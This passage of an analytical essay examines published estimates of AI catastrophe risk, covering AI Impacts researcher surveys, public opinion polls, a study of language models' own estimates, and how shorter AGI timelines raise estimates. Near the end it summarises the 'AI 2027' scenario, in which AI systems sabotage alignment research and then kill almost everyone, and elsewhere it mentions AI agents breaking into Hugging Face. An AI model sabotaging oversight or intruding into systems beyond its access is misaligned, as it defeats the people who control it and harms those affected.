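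Neither document presented new evidence that could raise anyone's estimate. But they probably made people more willing to state one, because they eased the fear Bensinger had described of sounding like a crank. After Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement that used the word "extinction", a researcher who put the risk at 10% could point to respected people who also took it seriously. The letters also gave reporters an obvious reason to ask experts how likely they thought disaster was.

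The dates only partly support this explanation. Bengio and Amodei gave their figures after both the pause letter and the extinction statement had appeared. Christiano and Hinton gave theirs between the two, so the statement cannot have prompted them. Christiano also wrote that people often asked him for a number, which suggests that the habit began in his own circle well before journalists took it up. The letters seem to have spread the practice rather than started it. By September 2026, when the subject reached a still larger public, Axios described leading AI researchers as "routinely" calculating the risk of human extinction.

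### New speakers and changed minds

The table contains eight figures from four people, none of them public before 2023. Hinton and Bengio, who gave one figure each, said they had recently become much more worried. Christiano's five figures are consistent with his earlier remarks, so they don't imply that he had changed his mind. The last figure is a range from Amodei, and there is no earlier figure from him to compare it with.

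About a quarter of the new high estimates came from people who had changed their minds. They made up half of the people who gave the new estimates, and their share of the publicity was surely larger, since Hinton's resignation drew more attention than any post by an alignment researcher could. These proportions are rough, because other people also gave estimates in 2023. But a rise in the average published estimate that year would mostly be due to more people starting to publish.

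The fact that these two changed their minds is still important evidence. Neither came from the few institutes that had produced most of the earlier estimates, and both had strong personal reasons to be hopeful about the technology they had helped invent. But their changes of mind were not fully independent, because they were long-standing colleagues reacting to the same models.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award and then the head of AI research at Meta, saw those models too and did not change his view. Bove reports that he called the idea that AGI would develop dangerous and uncontrollable abilities overnight "utterly impossible". The computer scientist Perry Metzger argued that people would probably have years or decades to steer AI in the right direction before it could turn on its creators. Hinton and Bengio had not claimed that disaster would come overnight, so these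 replies do not fully answer them. Neither LeCun nor Metzger gave a percentage in that exchange. People who think a danger is remote have little reason to estimate its probability, so a list of published probabilities will include too few of them.

Some of the alarming numbers published in 2023 also came from earlier surveys. Bove cites a Stanford University report of April 2023 in which 36% of researchers said that entrusting AI with important decisions could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The result came from a survey of language researchers in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT, so it cannot reflect any reaction to the events of 2023. The 36% is also a share of people, not a probability of catastrophe. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey of late 2023 was 5%, lower than every figure in the table.

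## One question put to machine-learning researchers four times

Hinton and Bengio grew much more worried in the first half of 2023, but the median answer among machine-learning researchers did not change that year. The AI Impacts survey, led by Katja Grace, asked researchers in 2016, summer 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 how likely advanced AI was to have an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. The median answer was 5% in each of the first three waves.

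AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. The median answer to another of its questions, about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, had risen from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, but the answers themselves suggest a much smaller change in the typical researcher's worry. A doubling of that worry would be the best evidence so far that ordinary AI researchers changed their minds along with the famous ones.

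### Who received the questionnaire and who replied

In 2016 and 2022, Grace's team wrote to people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. Of these, 15% answered, compared with about 17% in 2022 and somewhat more than 15% in 2016.

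The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that for the 2024 wave, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, or 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but that cannot be right, because the 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents.

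Grace tried to keep people's opinions about risk from affecting whether they replied. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger. The team paid respondents $50 each, about $100,000 in total, and sent an advance notice and several reminders. In 2022, Grace had also tested invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford University and MIRI, and found no systematic difference in who replied.

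### Four questions about the worst outcomes

The oldest question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. Respondents leave out tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. In the wording quoted in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and then divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents did. The worst outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

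Müller and Bostrom's HLMI, however, only had to match a typical person in most professions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) wrongly applies that definition to AI Impacts' figures, so its readers would think the researchers were asked about a weaker kind of AI than they actually were.

The other three questions ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the date:

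- The general question asks about "future AI advances" and sets no date.
- The loss-of-control question asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and also sets no date.
- The 100-year question repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

None of these three questions includes an instruction to assume that HLMI exists. Each respondent gets one of them at random, and nearly everyone also gets the "extremely bad" question. In 2023 about half the respondents got the general question, and about a quarter got each of the other two.

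| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% | not reported |
| General question, median | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Loss-of-control question, median | not asked | 10% | 10% | not reported |
| 100-year question, median | not asked | not asked | 5% | not reported |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

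The medians up to 2023 come from AI Impacts, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio. Only the general question can show a change between 2023 and 2024, because Portfolio gives no separate 2024 medians for the other three. Saying that researchers' estimates doubled between 2016 and 2024 would mean comparing the "extremely bad" question in 2016 with the general question in 2024.

Changing a few words in the question raised the median answer from 5% to 10% within one wave, which is as far as it moved between 2023 and 2024 with the wording unchanged. The question about humans losing control of AI should get lower answers than the general one, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. But its median was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so a difference between the two groups is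 unlikely to explain this. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that another team, Zhang and colleagues, found a median of 2% on a similar question about extremely bad outcomes. Two surveys of AI researchers can therefore differ by a factor of two or more even if opinion has not changed between them.

### How much the answers moved between 2023 and 2024

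| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General question, median | 5% | 10% |
| General question, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10%, all three extinction questions | 44–48% (calculated) | 51% |

The mean rose by 2.1 points, or about an eighth, while the median doubled. Because answers clustered at 5% and 10%, a few people moving to 10% could have doubled the median. The share of answers at 10% or above in each wave would show how many did.

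Portfolio combines the three extinction questions for 2024 and reports that 51% of 1,489 people gave an answer of 10% or higher. For 2023, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton 2024) gives a range of 41.2% to 51.4% across the separate questions. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control question, because the other two had medians of 5%, so at most half of their answers could be 10% or higher. The shares for the general and 100-year questions must lie between 41.2% and 50%, and one of them must be 41.2%. Weighting each question by the number of people who saw it gives a combined share of 44% to 48% for 2023.

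The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was three to seven percentage points higher in 2024. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about three points, so the rise could be barely distinguishable from noise, or it could be a real shift by about one researcher in fifteen. The rise in the mean is just as marginal. Hanania reports that half of the 2024 answers lay between 1% and 25%. If their standard deviation was 20 to 25 points, which fits that spread, the margin of error on the difference between the two means is about two points.

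AI Impacts also asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. According to Portfolio, the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, which suggests that some respondents became more worried. Respondents chose from a few fixed options, so a preference for round percentages could not affect their answers. The same 2024 respondents were evenly divided, however, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

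Worry among respondents most likely rose slightly. The larger claim, that the typical researcher now thinks disaster is twice as likely, depends on where the median answer happened to fall.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 waves, but the medians for all three repeated questions stayed the same. This makes a profession-wide shift in views in 2023 unlikely, though some researchers may have changed their estimates.

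### The researchers who did not answer

The most common objection to the survey is that most of the people invited never replied. A commenter under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Scientific American made a similar charge in the title of its article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

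Grace replied in October 2025 that a low response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A comparable survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. The response rate of Grace's survey is therefore no worse than those of similar surveys, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

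Her evidence about how respondents behaved is more useful. Extinction first comes up on the third page of questions, and only about 15% of those who look at any questions leave without answering one. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. If many unconcerned researchers were leaving because the extinction questions annoyed them, more should have left when they saw those questions.

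Grace also checked whether people already worried about AI had raised the result. Of the 2023 respondents, 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough upper limit on the share who were AI safety specialists. Among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median was also 5%. This is her strongest reply, since people who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire to promote their view of it.

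The survey leaves out people who avoid it because they dislike such research. Grace knew of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they could make up about 10% of non-respondents. In 2024 she added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only twelve of the thousands who had not replied used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from research like this, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from existing problems.

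Grace's defence is stronger for the 2023 median of 5% than for the 2024 median of 10%. She tested the 2023 result against a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end, and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers she collected, which was still 5%. The same test brings the median of the combined 2024 answers below 10%, because only 51% of those answers were 10% or more. The smaller of her two adjustments, which uses the 47.5th percentile, also brings it below 10%.

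Biased participation would produce a false rise only if the bias changed between waves. If worried researchers were always slightly more likely to reply, every wave would overstate concern by a similar amount, and the trend would still be accurate. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, so the mix of respondents may well have changed. Suppose that 45% of everyone invited in 2024 would have answered 10% or more, about the same as in 2023. If 11.3% of those people replied and 8.9% of everyone else did, the overall response rate would be 10%. The share of respondents answering 10% or more would then be the reported 51%, even if no researcher had changed their mind.

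Gaps of this size between groups do occur. In 2023 women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate cannot have affected the results much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate pulled the 2023 risk estimate down. If more of them replied in 2024, that alone would have raised the median.

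### Changed venues and missing companies

The move from two venues to six came before the 2023 wave, so it cannot explain the rise between 2023 and 2024.

Removing people who had been invited by mistake cut the number of 2024 replies by 472, or 23%. Grace had criticised the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues partly because they seemed to have excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. Excluding people who were never meant to be asked is reasonable and may not affect the result, but a comparison with 2023 is safe only if the team applied the same rule to both waves.

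Portfolio also reports that, as the survey team acknowledges, researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI are probably underrepresented, because those companies have published less and less at the venues from which the team draws its list. These researchers see new systems first, while the published authors surveyed increasingly learn about the strongest models from outside. Including more company researchers could move the estimate either way, since in the last few years they have included both frightened insiders, such as Hubinger, and scientists as dismissive as LeCun was when he worked at Meta.

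### Dates that contradict each other

AI Impacts asks respondents when two versions of human-level AI will be possible, HLMI and "full automation of labor." AI Impacts (2022) counts an occupation as automatable when machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation means this is true of every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, or at most very slightly later.

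In 2023 the researchers' 50% date for full automation was 69 years later than their 50% date for HLMI. In the 2024 wave the gap was 56 years, with full automation at 2098 and HLMI at 2042. Portfolio says that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and the wording of the questions may explain part of it. The first survey, in 2016, also found a gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave full automation a 50% chance within 100 years, while the combined HLMI forecast reached 50% after 45 years.

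Quoting only the HLMI date means choosing the earlier of two contradictory answers. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes its own headline figure as biased because it leaves out the full-automation question.

Grace concedes that the researchers' predictions are inconsistent and that many must be wrong, because they differ so widely. Her solution is to keep asking every version of the question and report how much the answers differ. She adds that a group's average may still be good when its members are individually unreliable. This is true of some forecasting questions, but nobody can check whether it holds for extinction.

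Respondents whose answers about dates contradict each other by half a century are probably not accurate to within a few percentage points about catastrophe, so neither 5% nor 10% is a very reliable measure of the danger. The surveys can still detect changes if respondents make the same mistakes each time. Both 50% dates moved earlier between 2023 and 2024, by 5 years for HLMI and 18 for full automation, so the two versions of the question show the same direction of change despite producing different dates.

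Portfolio describes the expected wait for HLMI as shrinking from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time that passed between the two dates, so the expected arrival date moved 19 years earlier.

### What respondents meant by 5% or 10%

Headlines in January 2024 said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but most respondents were asked a question that combined extinction with severe disempowerment. Grace says she included disempowerment because she cares about outcomes that effectively end humanity's story, whether or not everyone dies. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a given answer refers to literal extinction. She suspects the share is low, since some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind.

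Their other answers fit that suspicion. In the 2024 wave, 83% of respondents thought AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. Both surveys show that researchers who answer 5% are rarely preoccupied with extinction.

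In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts reports that nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Some critics suspect that people who are not used to tiny probabilities write 5% when they mean "almost zero". This is plausible, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates fell sharply when it asked for odds. Grace replied that a person who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She also noted that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest, when they should have given lower ones if thinking harder led people to tiny probabilities. Her reply is fairly convincing about the median, but, as she accepts, some of the 0% and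 1% answers probably do stand for much smaller numbers.

Reporting errors can also mislead anyone comparing waves. Felton's article calls the 2023 figure of 5% a mean, but it was the median. The Czech technology site SMARTmania correctly reports a mean of 18% for 2024. A reader who compared the two figures as means would wrongly conclude that the estimate had more than tripled.

In December 2024, while the fourth wave was under way, AI Impacts published Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with new charts and open-source code that make the calculations easier to check. A reanalysis can reveal arithmetic mistakes and show full distributions where the original gave medians. It uses the same 2,778 respondents, so it has no data on the views of the 85% of invited researchers who did not answer.

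The 2024 results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered. The gap is easy to miss because Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's warning came the same month, and SMARTmania presented the results beside interviews with frightened laboratory staff. Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, can explain why a few respondents moved from 5% to 10%.

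## Whether estimates followed public attention

The number of high estimates rose in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026, both times while AI catastrophe was prominent in the news. Public attention could have caused these increases in several ways, each of which would show up differently in the data.

Public attention may change what people believe. A researcher who reads about extinction every day for a month may come to think it more likely, either because the arguments are good or because a familiar danger feels closer. The same people would then give higher answers to the same question, even in an anonymous survey, and some of the rise would probably fade as news coverage declined.

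Attention may instead prompt people to state estimates they already held. In that case, public statements would become more common while answers to confidential surveys stayed the same, and older private records would show that people similar to those now speaking publicly were already worried.

Journalists may also seek out striking numbers and repeat them. Mentions of estimates would then grow much faster than the number of people giving them. The same few names would keep coming up, and if someone had given several figures, journalists would repeat the highest one most, often without its definition.

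### What repeated polls show

Only polls that repeat a question can show whether the public was persuaded, and Our World in Data notes that long-run comparable data on opinion about AI are rare. The best series on extinction is from the polling firm YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) put this question to 20,810 adults in April 2023, and the firm asked it again that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing site, reports the result for late 2024. YouGov (2025) gives two more results, and YouGov (2026) adds one from the following spring.

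| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The later samples had about 1,100 people and a margin of error of about four points, so a gap between two of them has to exceed five or six points to be meaningful. The fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% were both larger than that. Concern fell when extinction left the headlines, but by spring 2026 it was about where it had been three years earlier. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if public attention was persuading people. But the recovery was complete before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and Coxon resigned, so neither event can explain it.

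Even polls with identical wording may not be comparable. The extinction question was the last of three in an April 2023 poll. In 2026 it came thirtieth, after a list of other AI harms, including deepfakes and weapons, that may have made respondents more worried.

The YouGov series starts after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show how much the release raised concern. A separate British series covers that period. In 2023, after six years of tracking, the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points, according to YouGov.

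Polls on AI in general go back further but don't agree with one another. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found 37% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52% by mid-2026. The Gallup (2026) survey with Bentley University found that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Neither series can substitute for a catastrophe estimate, since someone can be more concerned than excited because of jobs or privacy without thinking about extinction.

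### Polls that don't form a trend

The most quoted polls about extinction each used a different question.

| Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| August 2025 | Robots or AI are among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% |
| October 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
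| May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

YouGov ran the first three polls, and the October one was for Yahoo News. The August 2023 figures come from WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023), and the August 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the May and June poll, which the magazine The Argument conducted with 3,008 registered voters. The 63% comes from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the 73% comes from the Quinnipiac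 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Differences in question wording explain much of the apparent swing in public fear across the polls of October 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, which seem to show it halving and then more than doubling within a year. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of destroying humanity could fairly call that a moderate or significant risk, but would hardly call the outcome likely. SmarterArticles writes that belief "rose on cue" with the September warnings, but the earlier figure it cites, Yahoo's 53%, comes from a different question.

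"Likely" may not mean much in these polls. In the Yahoo poll of 1,770 adults, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, but 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% called both outcomes likely. Few people who had thought it through would expect both, though the two are not strictly contradictory. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, so many of the 27% seem to hold the belief loosely.

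In March 2026, before the events of that summer and September, and again after them in September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said more harm, little changed from March. If the warnings persuaded many people that AI was dangerous, this did not show in their answers. But the question isn't about extinction, so people may have become more afraid of a distant disaster without changing their answer.

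### The timing test

The AI Impacts survey allows a better test of whether researchers were persuaded, because public attention was higher before one wave than before another. The October 2023 wave followed fourteen months that AI Impacts calls "eventful", which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. The median estimate stayed at 5%.

The next wave came in December 2024, when AI catastrophe was getting less public attention. According to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, which relays a Bloomberg article from September 2026, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the article, while the public focused mainly on AI's economic effects. YouGov's lowest reading, 36%, is from around the start of that December. Researchers' median nevertheless rose to 10%.

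If researchers' answers followed the news, the median should have risen in 2023 and then stayed level or fallen. It didn't follow that pattern, which is evidence against a large, quick effect of publicity on the typical researcher. This doesn't rule out a small effect, because many researchers can change their answers modestly without shifting a median that falls on a round number. The later rise was also small relative to the range of answers, so it is weak evidence that researchers moved in the opposite direction from the public.

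Public attention might also have affected estimates with a delay, since a researcher who first met the arguments in 2023 may have needed a year to take them seriously. Publicity could also have changed who answered. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 2024 invitations went to people who had published in 2023, and some of them may have entered the field because of the excitement about ChatGPT. Their answers could have raised the median even if no one had changed their mind.

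Publicity can also attract people who are already worried, like the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. A poll of such people would show high concern even if the publicity had changed nobody's mind.

The researchers' survey has no wave after September 2026, and a new one could not cleanly separate the effect of attention from that of evidence, because the publicity and the agents' break-ins came within weeks of each other. The survey also adds to public attention itself. AI Impacts says the paper on its first wave was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

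### Numbers people already held and numbers that get repeated

In 2023 public statements multiplied while the researchers' median did not move. People disclosing views they already held would produce this pattern, but so would a few people changing their minds, as Hinton and Bengio did. In Bensinger's confidential 2021 survey, safety researchers gave a median of 30% to a broad kind of AI disaster. A safety researcher who publicly says "more than 10%" in 2026 is within the range that colleagues gave privately five years earlier, though the estimates are for different outcomes.

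In September 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a number he considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that those who agreed mostly had something to say. The interviews show that such views exist inside the companies, but not how common they are or when the speakers formed them.

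The effects of repeating estimates are easier to see. The *AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates by eleven well-known people, taken largely from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. If each range is replaced by its midpoint, the list's median is 20%, four times the researchers' median in 2023. The list follows a sentence about extinction risk but gives Christiano's estimate as 46%, which is his figure for any irreversibly bad future. A reader who saw only the list would think he put the risk of mass death at more than twice his actual estimate.

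### What 241 language models answered

Language models now repeat these numbers too. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026), a psychologist at the University of Jena, gave 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, word for word. Kauk ran each model five times at each of its reasoning settings and asked for a probability, a 90% interval, a likely cause and a short explanation. The 3,330 requests cost about $35.

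| | 241 models, November 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' training data probably included the question and its published answers, but the models didn't simply copy the researchers' median or mean. Their 10% estimate is closer to the figure that Ord made standard, which is also the lower end of Hinton's range. The estimate can't come mainly from the 2024 survey's median, because nearly half of the models came out before March 2026, months before AI Impacts published that result, and newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones. The newer half's estimates did vary less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for the older half.

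Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and are plausibly an average of what people have written, adjusted by the developers' training. He found words such as "survey", "expert" or "forecaster" in 18% of the explanations. This is a rough measure of how much the models borrow from other people's estimates, because it misses models that repeat a figure without mentioning a source and includes explanations that mention experts without taking a number from them.

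More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. This result fits less well with pure repetition. The expensive models may know more of the safety literature or judge AI's abilities better. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training.

Counting these models as 241 independent opinions would be a mistake, since their agreement probably reflects shared sources. Their agreement could still influence people, because anyone who asks a chatbot for a probability will probably get something near 10%, and may then repeat that number in a survey or an article that later models train on.

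### Whether laboratories use high numbers as marketing

Axios reports that many people read Hubinger's September 2026 estimate as fear marketing, because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. A warning that a product might end humanity also implies that the product is very powerful, which appeals to investors. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans said that AI leaders warn of human extinction to make their products look more powerful or important. About half thought the leaders believed what they said.

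Hubinger's comments make poor advertising. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and later called the risk from existing models low, so he was admitting that a future product might be unsafe while playing down the power of the current one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* also notes that the figure was his personal view, not a company estimate. Such warnings can also hurt the business. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted development paused and 31% wanted it to continue, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence.

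Estimates this large cannot have come from marketing, because Ord published his in 2020 while at a university and Hinton gave his after leaving Google. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%, and that sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies. Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25% in October 2023, long before the planned share sale, and his 2025 estimate of 25% is the top of that range.

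This evidence is about whether the estimates are sincere, and a company can profit from a sincere warning. Laboratories also attract people who expect AI to become extremely powerful, so high estimates would be common there even if nobody exaggerated. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to understate the risk, since they would lose money if frightened voters demanded a halt. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was asked about marketing and told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

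## How shorter AGI timelines raised estimates

When Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in 2023, both said that human-level AI seemed much closer than they had thought. Expecting AGI sooner can raise an estimate of catastrophe in two ways. If the estimate only covers the years up to a certain date, AGI is more likely to arrive in time to cause a catastrophe within that period. An earlier arrival also leaves fewer years for safety research and regulation, so AGI may be more dangerous when it comes.

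### How much each effect can add

Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 65% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Their estimate of catastrophe by 2070 is 65% × 15% = 9.75%. After seeing new models, they raise the chance of AGI by 2070 to 90%. If they keep the danger from AGI at 15%, their estimate rises to 13.5%. If they raise the danger to 20% because they think people will have too little time to prepare, their estimate rises to 18%.

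The estimate has nearly doubled, rising by 8.25 points. The arrival effect accounts for 3.75 of those points and the preparation effect for 4.5. Applying the changes in the opposite order gives 5 points for arrival and 3.25 for preparation, so any such split is approximate.

The arrival effect disappears when an estimate has no end date. Someone who is sure that AGI will come eventually, and thinks it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, will answer 15% whether they expect it in 2035 or 2095. Shorter timelines can raise their answer only through the preparation effect. The exception is someone who used to doubt that AGI would ever come and no longer does.

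An estimate can also have a hidden end date. Bengio's 20% in 2023 had none, but he told ABC that one of his inputs was a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. The rest of his reasoning must then have been worth about 40%. If he had earlier put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 5%, the same reasoning would have given 2%. His estimate could have risen tenfold without any change in how dangerous he thought such AI would be. (The 5% is only an illustration.)

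How much shorter timelines raise an estimate of catastrophe depends on the date the estimate runs to. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, raised her probability that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, but her probability for 2050 only from 50% to 60%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone who shared these probabilities and assumed a constant 15% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrived would have raised their estimate of catastrophe by 2036 from 2.25% to 5.25%, but their estimate for 2050 only from 7.5% to 9%.

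If timelines shorten further, estimates of catastrophe by 2100 may barely rise, because many forecasters with short timelines already think AGI before then is very likely. Shorter timelines alone could likewise have raised Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 to no more than 7.9%.

The preparation effect is harder to calculate, because nobody knows how much an extra year of preparation reduces the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports forecasts from its expert panel, LEAP, gives a rough indication. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. On those figures, AGI in 2028 would probably arrive before any of the three had restricted a release, and AGI in 2034 would probably arrive after at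 least one had.

Those dates would probably change if AI progress sped up, since governments respond to what AI can do. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models.

The scenario *AI 2027* shows what too little preparation might look like. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, explained the plot in *50* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP. In early 2027, AI systems come close to automating all coding. Within about a year, AI systems doing AI research produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The leading company finds signs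 that its systems are sabotaging alignment research, but a Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down.

If they race on, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. If they slow down, the company has a few months to switch to safer methods, which happen to work. Lifland said the team also tried to write a good ending in which alignment needed more than two or three months, but had trouble making it realistic because of what it required of international politics. The endings reflect the team's beliefs about racing and are not independent evidence that a few months would decide the outcome.

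In this story, time is scarce after AI has become very capable. *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, an essay from September 2025, similarly treats how long people have to get AI right as a main source of risk. Its writer would probably be content with a thousand years, but thinks people should stop building AI now if they have only ten. A forecast that AGI will come in 2030 instead of 2040 doesn't directly imply anything about the length of that period, so two people can agree on the date of AGI and disagree about whether the dangerous part will last six months or twenty years.

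### What experts expect from fast and slow progress

The ninth wave of LEAP, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked respondents to estimate the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, under different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

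| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The arrival effect alone would make the two rows converge, because a slow start delays powerful AI but by 2100 there would have been seventy more years to build it. The ratio between them falls from about twelve in 2030 to five in 2050, but it is still five in 2100.

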